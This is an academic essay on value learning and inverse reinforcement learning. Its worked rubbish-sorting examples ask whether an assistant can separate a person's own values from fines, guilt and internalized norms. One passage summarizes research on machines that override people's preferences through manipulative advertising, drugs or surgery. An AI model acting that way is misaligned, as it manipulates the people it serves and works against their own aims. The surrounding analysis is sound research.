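# Internalized Norms and the Separation of Reward from Penalty in Value Learning

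## Reward, penalty and norm in learning what people value

A value learner is a computer system that infers what a person values from her behaviour, statements or feedback, and then acts for her accordingly. This approach is meant to help because few people can write down what they want in enough detail for a machine to carry it out. Nate Soares described the difficulty in *The value learning problem*, a technical report whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. A very capable machine would act as its makers had programmed it, and the program might not fit their intentions well. Soares discussed ways to build a system that learns what to value, and the questions that arise once a system models its operators' preferences and acts on them.

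Researchers in this field usually represent what someone wants by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard framework. A decision maker faces a set of states of the world and a set of actions. Her reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is *r(s, a)*, a table of probabilities gives the state that comes next, and a discount factor *β* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Her policy is the rule by which she picks actions. The best policy has the highest expected value of

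*r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …*

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the reward is easy to specify: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But nobody knows what numerical rewards to assign for scrambling an egg.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Behaviour is only one source of evidence about what people value, and it can be awkward to provide. *Scalable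 agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it is much easier to say you want coffee every morning at eight than to make it yourself at eight for several days while a machine watches.

Inferring a reward from a person's behaviour relies on the assumption, stated in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), that the person acts effectively to get what she wants. How much this assumption matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two uses. Whether the inferred reward matches the expert's real motives is unimportant to an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert, so long as the copying goes well, but it is all that matters to an engineer who wants to know what the person prefers. For this second use, Skalse and Abate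 assume a "true underlying reward function" and a behavioural model that links it to conduct, and they show that a very mild error in the behavioural model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

Here, "true reward" means the part of a person's motivation that a value learner is supposed to serve. Some people may not have such a part, though the phrase suggests that everyone does.

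### Taking the penalty out

Drivers who avoid a toll road may dislike the road or the toll. Their trips look the same, but if the government scraps the toll, a route planner should send only the drivers who disliked the toll down that road. The toll is an external penalty, meaning an unwelcome consequence that other people or institutions attach to an action, such as a fine or open disapproval. A system that acts for someone should serve her wants and not her fear of a fine, so its designer has a reason to subtract the fine's effect from the motivation inferred from her behavior.

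When a designer subtracts a fine from the estimate of what a person values, a competent assistant will still help her avoid the fine while it is in force, because avoiding it saves her money. The designer aims to treat the fine as a fact about the world rather than about her, so that the assistant's model of her values stays the same when the fine changes.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, distinguish people who like to give from people who would rather not give but dislike saying no. They ran a door-to-door fund-raiser in which some households received a flyer announcing the exact time of the visit, so that people could arrange to be in or out. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door. The researchers estimated from the responses that refusing a solicitor costs a person $3.80 in social pressure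 when the charity is in-state and $1.40 when it is out-of-state, and that the campaigns on average left potential donors worse off. A value learner that treated every donation as a sign of wanting to donate would steer its owner towards more collectors.

The simplest model of the split is additive. Write *v* for a person's own value of complying with a rule, *p* for the penalty she avoids by complying, and *c* for the effort. She complies when

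*v + p > c*.

Legal economists use a version with more terms. In the model that Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, apply to littering, a person litters if and only if

*b > G_ind + G_dep + P · F*,

where *b* is what she gains by littering, *G_ind* is the guilt she would feel whether or not the law forbade it, *G_dep* is the extra guilt of breaking a law, *P* is the probability that the authorities catch her and *F* is the fine. The gain *b* does the work of *c*, since what a litterer gains is mostly the effort she saves. The product *P · F* is why a penalty "of 3" can stand for a fine of 30 that catches one offender in ten.

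If a person's motives simply add up, a designer can remove one and keep the rest. This requires separability, which means that changing a penalty leaves the person's other motives unchanged. Economists routinely assume it. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom varied it, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues, in a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danish buyers want from a car under the existing tax and then used those preferences to compute what would happen at other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could improve the welfare of most citizens, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The assumption seems safe enough for cars, since few people like a car more or less because of how much the state charges for it.

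Rules about how to behave are a harder case because they are often also norms, shared standards of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Economists of law usually add that people must approve of the conduct, at least mildly, and not merely engage in it. *Norms in Law and Economics* defines norms as regularities of behaviour that rest at least in part on such attitudes. A sanction is any bad consequence that a person faces for breaking a norm. *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, by Posner and Rasmusen, lists six kinds. Breaking a norm can harm the offender directly, as when someone drives on the wrong side of the road and crashes. It can cause guilt, which a thief may feel even if he is certain that nobody will catch him, or shame, which a professor may feel when his colleagues learn of his arrest. It can also reveal something the offender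 would rather have hidden, as when an applicant wears casual clothes to an interview. Finally, the offender can be punished by one particular person, such as a wronged spouse, or by many people, such as neighbours who stop inviting him to dinner.

A designer cannot simply exclude everything on this list that a person fears. The driver wants to avoid crashing for her own sake, so a system that serves her should count that. Losing dinner invitations seems like a fine. Guilt is harder to classify because nobody else imposes it at the time and repealing the rule might not remove it, but it still hurts and people act to avoid it.

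### Four householders

Suppose a city requires households to sort their rubbish. For each household, the effort of sorting is as bad as losing 4, and the fine for not sorting is 3. Neighbours cannot see the bins, so the fine is the only external penalty. Four householders live under the rule.

A sees some point in sorting and values it at 2. B has no liking for it but would feel guilt of 5 if she did not sort. C endorses sorting as worth doing and values it at 5. D also valued it at 5 before the city introduced the fine, but she has since come to see sorting as a way to avoid a charge and now values it at 2.

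All four sort today. Now the city lifts the fine, leaving the rule itself on the books.

| Householder | Motive apart from the fine | With the fine | Without the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | own value of 2 | 2 + 3 = 5: sorts | 2: stops |
| B | guilt of 5 at not sorting | 5 + 3 = 8: sorts | 5: continues |
| C | endorses sorting at 5 | 5 + 3 = 8: sorts | 5: continues |
| D, if the change in her is reversible | 5 before the fine, 2 under it | 2 + 3 = 5: sorts | 5: continues |
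| D, if the change in her is lasting | 5 before the fine, 2 under it | 2 + 3 = 5: sorts | 2: stops |

Designers invented the subtraction for people like A. An assistant that runs her household might be able to buy a sorted collection for 4. If it has watched her sort and attributes the whole 5 to her own taste, it will keep paying 4 after the repeal for something she values at 2. An assistant that subtracted the fine will cancel the service, and A will be glad.

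Real recyclers' values are not given as numbers, but the types are recognisable. Czajkowski, Hanley and Nyborg (2014) found three groups in their study. "Duty-oriented" recyclers would pay for more sorting and feel a strong personal duty to do it. They seem unafraid of their neighbours' judgement but tend to judge neighbours who do not sort. "Budget" recyclers are more likely to find sorting cumbersome, and the last group, "homo oeconomicus", is named after the self-interested agent of economics textbooks. Sweden comes close to a real case of the repeal. The law there obliges households to clean and sort their packaging, but the authorities almost never monitor or enforce it, according to *Recycling, Norms, and Convenience*, which draws on a survey of 798 households in the city of Eskilstuna. Swedes who sort anyway are presumably not much like A, but it is unclear whether they are like B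 or C, since a "feeling of duty" could describe either woman.

### What to count for B and D

B can be grouped with C when predicting what happens after the repeal, but deciding what she wants depends on where her guilt goes in the additive model. If it goes under *v*, her own value equals C's; if it goes under *p*, her own value is zero, the penalties she avoids total 8, and removing every penalty from the sum leaves her no reason to sort. Posner and Rasmusen treat guilt both ways, listing it among sanctions and also calling it "an element of the utility function".

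The choice of column matters because B and C are not equally well off. Once the fine is removed, B gets −4 if she sorts and −5 if she does not. C gets 5 − 4 = 1 if she sorts and 0 if she does not. They act alike because each is better off by 1 if she sorts. If each moved to a town with no sorting scheme and no norm of sorting, B would have nothing to feel guilty about and C would have nothing to take part in, so both would get 0. B would gain 4 by moving, and C would lose 1.

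The flyer on the doorknob worked in much the same way, by letting people avoid the request as well as refuse it. Some Norwegian households may also resemble B. In a study for Statistics Norway, Bruvoll and Nyborg report that households would pay about 87 US dollars per tonne to have others take over their sorting, and they argue that public appeals which increase voluntary recycling impose a burden on the people who respond. The figure shows that voluntary effort can be a burden, but it does not prove guilt, since C might also pay someone to do a tedious job that she thinks worth doing.

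One reason to think B's guilt is a fine she carries with her is that it may have come from other people. Posner and Rasmusen trace guilt at least partly to schooling, the example of adults and peers, and parents, who instil it for both selfish and altruistic motives and may instil more than is good for the child. A system that served B's guilt might therefore be serving her mother's interests.

Their own worked example counts against treating guilt as a foreign body. A young man could take a job worth 40 to him and then steal 30 from his employer without being caught. If he would feel no guilt, he will steal, and the employer foresees this and does not hire him. If his guilt would outweigh the 30, he will work honestly, so the employer hires him and makes a profit of 10, and he gets his 40. He never feels the guilt, because he never steals. If an adviser helped him get rid of his capacity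 for guilt, he would lose the job.

B's guilt may also have parts. Under Ayres and colleagues' two terms, she could feel guilt of 2 at leaving rubbish unsorted and another 3 at breaking the law. Lifting only the fine leaves both in place, and she keeps sorting. Repealing the rule as well removes the 3, and the remaining 2 is less than the effort of sorting, so she stops. How B behaves "without the penalty" therefore depends on how much of the law is removed along with it.

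D raises a different difficulty because separability fails for her. Her own value of sorting depends on whether there is a fine, or on whether there has ever been one. Her guilt is not in question, and the additive model describes her correctly at any given moment. Economists call it crowding out when a penalty weakens a motive that the person already had. Her conduct doesn't reveal the change, because she sorts both before the fine and under it, with a total motive of 5 each time. A learner that watched her before the fine and assumed separability would infer that she values sorting at more than 4, which was true at the time. It would predict that she carries on after the repeal, which is wrong if the change in her is lasting. A learner that somehow knew her present value of 2 and held it fixed would predict that she stops, which is wrong if the change is reversible.

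In the lasting case, D now differs from A only in her history. Both value sorting at 2, both stop, and an assistant that goes by present motives will cancel the sorted collection for both. A loses nothing she ever cared about, but D cared enough to sort unprompted before the fine changed that. She might say that she has simply stopped caring, or that the fine spoiled something.

Researchers disagree about whether people have existing values for an observer to find. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims that an observer can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with calibrated uncertainty. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is more cautious. It tries to separate each agent's own wants from her concern for others, and finds that ambiguity remains unless the observer sees the agents in several groups. Both papers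 assume that the values exist before anyone tries to infer them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects this assumption. It argues that people construct their preferences as they go, from memory, the present situation and the norms of their groups, so there are no pre-social preferences for an observer to uncover. This account would apply to C's endorsement as much as to B's guilt, and would make D's 5 as much a product of her surroundings as her 2.

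The designer of the assistant still has to enter a number for each woman, either 5 or 0 for B and either 5 or 2 for D. The example already gives every motive and every cost, so observing the bins further would not settle the choice. The designer needs an account of what "her true reward" means when only guilt keeps a person sorting, or when a fine has changed what she cares about.

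## A split that cannot be observed and a split that does not exist

The designer who must enter a number for each woman may hope that better data will supply it, which is reasonable for A. Under the fine, her motive to sort is 5, made up of a value of 2 and a penalty of 3, but a learner that observes only her sorted bin can't distinguish this from a value of 5 and no fear of the fine. The split is unidentifiable, meaning that there is a fact about it but the available data can't reveal it. A quantity is ill-defined if there is no single fact for data to reveal.

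D's value of sorting is mildly ill-defined. It was 5 before the fine and 2 under it, so it is definite once a date is chosen as the baseline. The baseline can also be a level of enforcement, such as none. For B, it has to be a criterion of ownership, meaning a rule about which of her motives count as hers. Given a suitable baseline, each woman's motives split into parts of a definite size.

For some people no baseline helps. Suppose a fifth householder, E, is too rich to care about the money but takes pride in never needing to be fined. With both the fine and the pride, her motive to sort is 5. With either one alone it is 0, because without the fine she has nothing to be proud of, and without the pride she doesn't care about the fine. Whichever is added second raises her motive from 0 to 5, so asking how much of the 5 comes from each is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its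 length. E's motive never divides into parts, unlike D's, which divides into 2 and 3 while the fine is in place.

### Many rewards for one policy

Research on inverse reinforcement learning has dealt mainly with unidentifiability. Many methods assume that people choose noisily, taking better options more often but not always. Rawat and Rust give the probability of action *a* in state *s* as proportional to exp(*Q(s, a)*/σ), where *Q(s, a)* is the value of taking *a* now and choosing well afterwards, and σ measures the noise. Economists call this the logit model, and computer scientists call it softmax or Boltzmann rationality. If σ is 1, the log odds of one action over another equal the difference between their *Q* values.

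A learner can therefore infer only differences in reward from behaviour. In a state with two actions, it must infer two rewards from one probability. For example, B sorts out of guilt, while C endorses sorting. After the repeal, each is better off by 1 if she sorts, so both sort about 73 per cent of the time, and a learner could not tell them apart however long it observed them.

Econometricians often deal with this by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, for instance by setting the value of doing nothing to 0. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about other situations. Guilt makes not sorting worth −5 to B, so a learner that anchors it at 0 will give her the same rewards as C. It will then predict that she would lose 1 by moving to the town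 without a sorting scheme, as C would, when she would actually gain 4.

There is more freedom when actions have later consequences. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward *r(s, a)* by

*r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)*,

where the sum runs over the states *s′* that may come next and *p* gives their probabilities. The new reward pays the person a bonus for the state she is about to enter and charges her for the state she is leaving. The payments cancel along the way, so her best policy stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the reward stays ambiguous in this way however rich the data. This does no harm while the world stays as it is. But if the transition probabilities change, two rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can recommend different things. Repealing a fine is a change of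 this kind, since being fined is one of the things that may follow from not sorting.

### When the person may be irrational

So far the learner has known how a person turns her wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy.

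Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. So a householder who sorts their waste might like sorting, be indifferent to it, or prefer to send everything to landfill, and the behavior would be compatible with all three.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out degenerate ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Three degenerate explanations fit any policy. The person may want nothing and behave as she does regardless, she may want exactly what she does at each moment, or she may want the reverse of what she does and always pick the worst option. A programmer could build each of these from the policy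 with a few extra lines of code, so in any reasonable programming language each is about as short as an explanation can be. Negating both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives one that fits just as well and is nearly the same length, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, which they argue for but do not prove. A sensible account of a person has to describe her biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway her bids more for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and their judgements about their own values vary even with the order of the questions. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

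Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help either. A woman who loves effort and fines, hates sorting, and always chooses the option she likes least would behave exactly like A at every level of the fine.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and roughly how they reason. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone, though people must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see which reward she has, if they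 knew what the procedure's parts stood for.

Later work has mostly supplied the missing assumption. Skalse and Abate note that a learner with the correct Boltzmann model will rank policies correctly, even though the reward is not unique. But they also showed that small errors in the model can do great damage. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes attempts to learn the behavioural model from tasks where the reward is already known. In a driving task, for example, researchers can estimate a driver's skill because they know she does not want to hit obstacles.

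*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still working out how to get what she wants. An observer who assumes only that her average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero can find her preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. Boltzmann rationality is a stronger assumption about how she chooses, and it gives guarantees on the error in the whole reward function that depend on how often she visited each state.

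In the sorting example, a modest assumption is enough to rule out the possibility that the woman loves fines. The assumption is that people generally dislike being fined and that their choices, though noisy, tend towards what they like.

### Watching A with and without the fine

Under that assumption, a change of environment is informative. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can recover a reward function up to a constant by watching a person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. Researchers have recently studied which environments to use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that some environments leave more ambiguity than others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement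 Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations in whichever one would be most informative. In their tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

The same idea works for A. Suppose that she no longer sorts every week or never, but follows the logit formula with σ equal to 1. Her log-odds of sorting are then

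*v + p − c*,

her value plus the penalty minus the effort. Under the fine, she sorts in about 73 per cent of weeks, which is a log-odds of +1. After the repeal she sorts in about 12 per cent, a log-odds of −2. The difference gives the weight of the fine, 1 − (−2) = 3. The learner also needs to know the effort of sorting, because her bins after the repeal reveal only that *v − c* is −2. If the effort is 4, her value is 2.

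The calculation is correct, but like the theorems, it assumes that A values sorting equally in both conditions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues explicitly state that their environments share one reward function and differ only in their dynamics. This assumption is reasonable for the applications they have in mind. A robotics lab might vary the friction or the mass of an object between demonstrations, and the person guiding the robot doesn't care more about the task because the object is heavier.

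For D the premise fails. Before the fine her log-odds are 5 − 4 = 1, and under it they are 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. A learner that compares these two periods will infer that the fine has no weight and that she values sorting at 5. If the change in her lasts, her log-odds fall to 2 − 4 = −2 after the repeal. A learner that compares the fine period with the repeal will then infer that the fine has a weight of 3 and that she values sorting at 2, as it did for A. Neither learner has made an arithmetic mistake, and more weeks of data would only make each more confident.

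If D's value may differ between the two conditions, the learner has two equations and three unknowns: her value with the fine, her value without it, and the weight of the fine. Trying a third level of the fine adds an equation but also another unknown. If the learner could tell from outside evidence, such as her reaction to parking fines, that a fine of this size has a weight of 3 for her, it could work out that her value under the sorting fine is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. It would then know every number in her case, but would still have to decide whether to serve the value of 5 she places on sorting without the fine or the value of 2 she places on it with the fine.

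A learner's actions can also change the reward it is trying to measure. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is a player, and its conduct creates the different environments in which it observes the other player. This collects data efficiently if the other player's reward does not change. But a household assistant that reminded D of the fine every week to see how she reacted might gradually weaken the value it was trying to learn.

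### Separating self-interest from concern for others

The closest thing in this literature to separating two kinds of motive is in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Villin and Dimitrakakis. They model each agent as having an intrinsic reward *r* of its own and an altruism level λ. In a pair, the reward that agent *i* acts on when its partner is *k* is

*r_i + λ_i r_k*.

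An agent with a λ of 0 is selfish, one with a positive λ cares about its partner, and one with a negative λ wants its partner to do badly. In larger groups, the second term uses the average of the other members' rewards.

The method varies the agent's partner instead of the fine. When partner *j* replaces *k*, agent *i* acts on *r_i + λ_i r_j*. Subtracting this from the expression for *k* leaves λ_i (*r_k − r_j*). The agent's own reward cancels, just as A's value did when the learner subtracted one log-odds from the other. The full proof also accounts for long-run consequences and for an observer who does not know the partners' rewards in advance. It shows that if each agent appears in two groups, and the world responds differently enough to its actions in the two, an observer can recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Within a single group, the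 intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even to an observer who already knows the altruism levels.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. Their preferred method had an altruism error of 0.024 when four agents took turns in different line-ups, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same number of demonstrations from a single line-up, the error was 0.352. Using several line-ups helped another of their methods much less, reducing its error from 0.059 to 0.040.

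They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work each shift. One likes delivering meals, one likes cooking them, and one likes both. With data from all three pairings, the program separated the chefs' tastes from their ill will well enough to build an artificial partner with any chosen degree of kindness. A rival method with data from only one pairing did much worse. It confused what a chef wanted with how the chef felt about others, so when the experimenters made its artificial partner kinder, the human-like chef working beside that partner was no better off, and sometimes worse off.

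The method works only if each agent has the same altruism level whoever it is with, and the same intrinsic reward in every group. The agents must also know each other's intrinsic rewards from the start, because otherwise their behaviour would change as they got to know each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that these are simplifications and suggest letting altruism depend on the situation and on past events. Real chefs may not fit these assumptions. Most people are kinder to some colleagues than to others, and a cook who shares enough shifts with someone who blocks the stove may stop liking to cook, which would put her in D's position, with the colleague in place of the fine.

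### The argument that there is no single split

These methods succeed when something stays the same while something else changes. The argument against the split is that, with norms and penalties, nothing suitable stays the same. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A designer can separate a person's reward from a penalty only if the reward stays put when the penalty changes.
2. Internalization moves the penalty inside the person, where it remains after enforcement stops.
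3. Penalties and laws alter the motives that people already have.
4. So there is no single split between what a person wants and what she fears.

Current methods assume Premise 1. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study machines that learn from the ratings of human evaluators, some of whom flatter or mislead. They model each rating as the sum of a hidden true reward, the evaluator's systematic bias, and noise. To remove the bias, the machine occasionally checks evaluators against "axioms", such as safety constraints or verifiable facts, and trusts those who pass. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that this recovers the true objective even if most evaluators are biased, so long as the truthful ones agree with the axioms more closely. The proof assumes that social pressure does not change the true reward. If an evaluator has come to believe what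 she once said to please others, it is unclear whether her rating still contains a bias to remove.

Premise 1 is too strong, though, as a claim about every kind of split. A shop's rent and takings may rise together, and its accountant can still list them separately. Similarly, D's motive under the fine is 2 of value and 3 of penalty, even though the value was once 5. But a designer cannot carry the remaining 2 over to a world without the fine. Premise 1 is true of a split that must still hold when the penalty changes, which is the kind the assistant needs.

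Premise 2 applies to B even if her motives never change. Lifting the fine leaves her guilt in place, and the designer can count that guilt either as her value or as a penalty. Premise 2 supports the conclusion because each choice gives a definite split and no data favour either one.

Premise 3 applies to D. It is an empirical claim, and its force depends on how often penalties change motives and by how much. The conclusion holds for D if a fine changed D. A designer who wanted to stop subtracting penalties altogether would need the effect to be common, and the Danish car tax suggests that it is slight in some areas.

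The premises therefore support the conclusion as worded for people like B and D. They do not show that no split exists, which would require people to be like E.

### The reply from baselines

The first reply to the argument is that a quantity can depend on a baseline and still be well defined. Economists state wages in the prices of a chosen year. The figure changes with the year, but that doesn't mean wages have no purchasing power. On this view, the question "What does D value?" is similarly incomplete until a baseline is specified.

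| Householder | Own value before the fine | Under the fine | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, if her guilt counts as her value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, if her guilt counts as a penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D, if the change in her is reversible | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| D, if the change in her is lasting | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Given the baseline, every entry is a fact about the woman in question, but only A and C have the same value whichever baseline the designer picks. The designer must choose a date for D and a criterion for B, since no date makes any difference for B.

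The reply preserves the split, but the facts that fill the table don't determine which entry to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this problem in an appendix about machines that override people's preferences, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to drugs or brain surgery. They imagine a person who follows one policy if the machine leaves her alone and another if it intervenes. Two accounts fit everything she does. In one, she is rational throughout and wants different things after the intervention. In the other, she wants the same things as before, and the machine has forced her to act against them.

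Armstrong and Mindermann find the second account more interesting, and say that a machine overrides a person's reward when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that reward badly. But they add that there is "no natural zero or default", so by their definition a machine also overrides an imperfect person's reward when it fails to make her perfectly rational. If we replace the brain surgery with the fine, the two accounts become two descriptions of D, that she now wants something else or that the city has pushed her away from what she wants. If the change lasts after the fine is repealed, an assistant that adopts the first description cancels her sorted collection, and one that adopts the second keeps it.

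Some people also have no baseline. A woman who grew up in a city that had always fined people for not sorting has no value from before the fine. The designer could ask what she would have valued if she had grown up elsewhere, but the answer depends on where and on who would have raised her. She still has a value under the current fine and may have another if it is repealed, so the reply works for her with fewer columns.

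It does not work for E. Her log-odds of sorting are +1 with the fine and −4 without it, so a learner that assumes her motives are additive will give the fine a weight of 5 and sorting a value of 0. It will then predict that she would pay up to 4 for an exemption from the scheme. E would turn down even a free exemption, because she takes pride in avoiding the fine and could not do so if it did not apply to her.

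## What it is to have internalized a norm

B and C both keep sorting after the city lifts the fine. Both have therefore internalized the norm of sorting, in the sense that they follow it without expecting an external penalty for breaking it. Under this definition, an observer can recognise an internalized norm from a person's behaviour, but the definition doesn't specify what motivates the person. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have explained that motivation differently, and only some of their accounts put the two women in the same class.

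### Guilt as a cost

Economists usually treat an internalized norm as a cost that a person bears for falling short of it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, give a simple version, which they take from a 2018 paper by Fehr and Schurtenberger:

*u = x − γ(c − c∗)²* if *c* is less than *c∗*, and *u = x* otherwise.

Here *u* is the person's overall utility, *x* is her material payoff, *c* is how much she cooperates, and *c∗* is how much cooperation the norm requires. *γ* measures how strongly she wants to follow the norm. Because the formula squares the shortfall, doubling it quadruples the resulting loss of utility. This loss is zero when she meets the norm, and she gets no extra reward for exceeding it.

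For B, let *c* be the share of her rubbish that she sorts, so that *c∗* is 1. Sorting a share *c* takes an effort of 4*c*, and sorting nothing makes her feel guilt of 5, so *γ* is 5. After the repeal, if she had to sort everything or nothing, she would sort everything, because an effort of 4 is less than guilt of 5. If she can choose any share, she will sort only 60 per cent, which gives her 2.4 in effort and 5 × 0.4² = 0.8 in guilt, the lowest possible total at 3.2. C, who gains 5*c* from sorting and puts in an effort of 4*c*, will sort everything. This difference depends on the shape of B's guilt curve. If her guilt grew in a straight line, as 5(1 − *c*), she would sort everything too.

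The formula also doesn't specify whether the penalty is guilt, shame or embarrassment, all of which Niszczota and Antoniou mention. To identify the norm, they had 1,153 people in Britain rate 11 ways of splitting £10 between two players, and paid a bonus to those whose rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common one. This measures a shared standard well, but it gives anyone who privately disagrees a reason to hide their view. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) distinguishes a personal norm, which varies between individuals, from an injunctive norm, which depends on the society and its culture. The two may conflict, and researchers can estimate each in a separate experiment.

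### Following a norm for its own sake

If B sorts to avoid guilt, sorting is a means to an end, like paying a bill on time to avoid a late fee. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argue instead, in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006), that people follow internalized norms as ends in themselves and are also disposed to punish others who break them. Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis developed a similar view in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (2018), and contrasted it with the theory that norms rest on mutual expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes this rival theory, in which a norm is an equilibrium of a game, held in place by self-fulfilling expectations. Nobody has to care about the norm for its own sake, and some norms persist even though most people dislike them, so the existence of a norm is poor evidence that anyone has internalized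 it.

An experiment on rats shows how to tell an end from a means. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes work by Parkinson and colleagues, who taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water. They then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick, so that it lost its appeal. The rats still pressed a lever that did nothing except show them the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar, they would have stopped, so the cue had become valuable in itself. Lifting the fine tests a householder in the same way. Sorting no longer saves her money, and an observer can see whether she carries on.

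But an end can be something to avoid as well as something to seek, and Rigoli counts both. Rats also avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue once paired with an electric shock. An unsorted bin may affect B the same way, long after anyone has scolded her about it. The phrase "an end in itself" could therefore apply to both women.

Their motives may even have the same origin. Animals prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. Similarly, a child whose parents scolded her about the rubbish might come to like the sight of a sorted bin because it meant she was safe. This is more speculative, since researchers have not yet shown that animals want the safety signal for its own sake.

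### Degrees of internalization

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, from psychology, describes four types of regulation, ordered from least to most internalized. In external regulation, a person acts for a reward or to avoid a punishment. In introjected regulation, she acts to avoid guilt or shame, or to keep her self-esteem. In identified regulation, she acts because she considers the action important. In integrated regulation, that judgement also fits the rest of her values. Deci and Ryan treat enjoyment separately, so a person can fully internalize sorting rubbish without liking it.

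On this scale, A's motivation for sorting is mostly external and B's is introjected. C's is at least identified, and it is integrated if it fits with the rest of how she lives. D's motivation was like C's before the fine, but under the fine it has become more external, like A's.

Psychologists usually place people on the scale by asking for their reasons. In 1989 Ryan and James Connell asked schoolchildren why they did their schoolwork. Children who gave introjected reasons tried hard but were more anxious and coped worse with failure. Those who gave identified reasons enjoyed school more. If the same holds for householders, B and C differ in more than the reasons they give, even when their bins look the same.

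A common scoring method for these questionnaires weights external reasons at −2, introjected reasons at −1, identified reasons at +1 and enjoyment at +2. Guilt is an introjected reason, so it gets a negative weight, as fear of punishment does, even though guilt comes from within.

### An internal reward for when the caregiver leaves

A scale of this kind describes the results of internalization but not how it happens. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates one way it might happen. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid that contains three obstacles and a green square. It can turn on the spot without penalty, but each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. While a simulated caregiver is present, the learner gets a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the square. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each.

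An ordinary reinforcement learner got good at reaching the square while the caregiver was there. After the caregiver left, its performance quickly dropped to zero. Nothing rewarded the trip any more, and every step forward still brought a penalty, so the program learned to stay put.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner an internal reward model, a neural network that they trained on the caregiver's past rewards to predict the reward for each action. This learner's utility is

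*U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i*,

where *R_e* is the reward from the environment (here only the cost of moving), *R_s* is the caregiver's reward and *R_i* is the internal model's prediction. *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With the internal model, the learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

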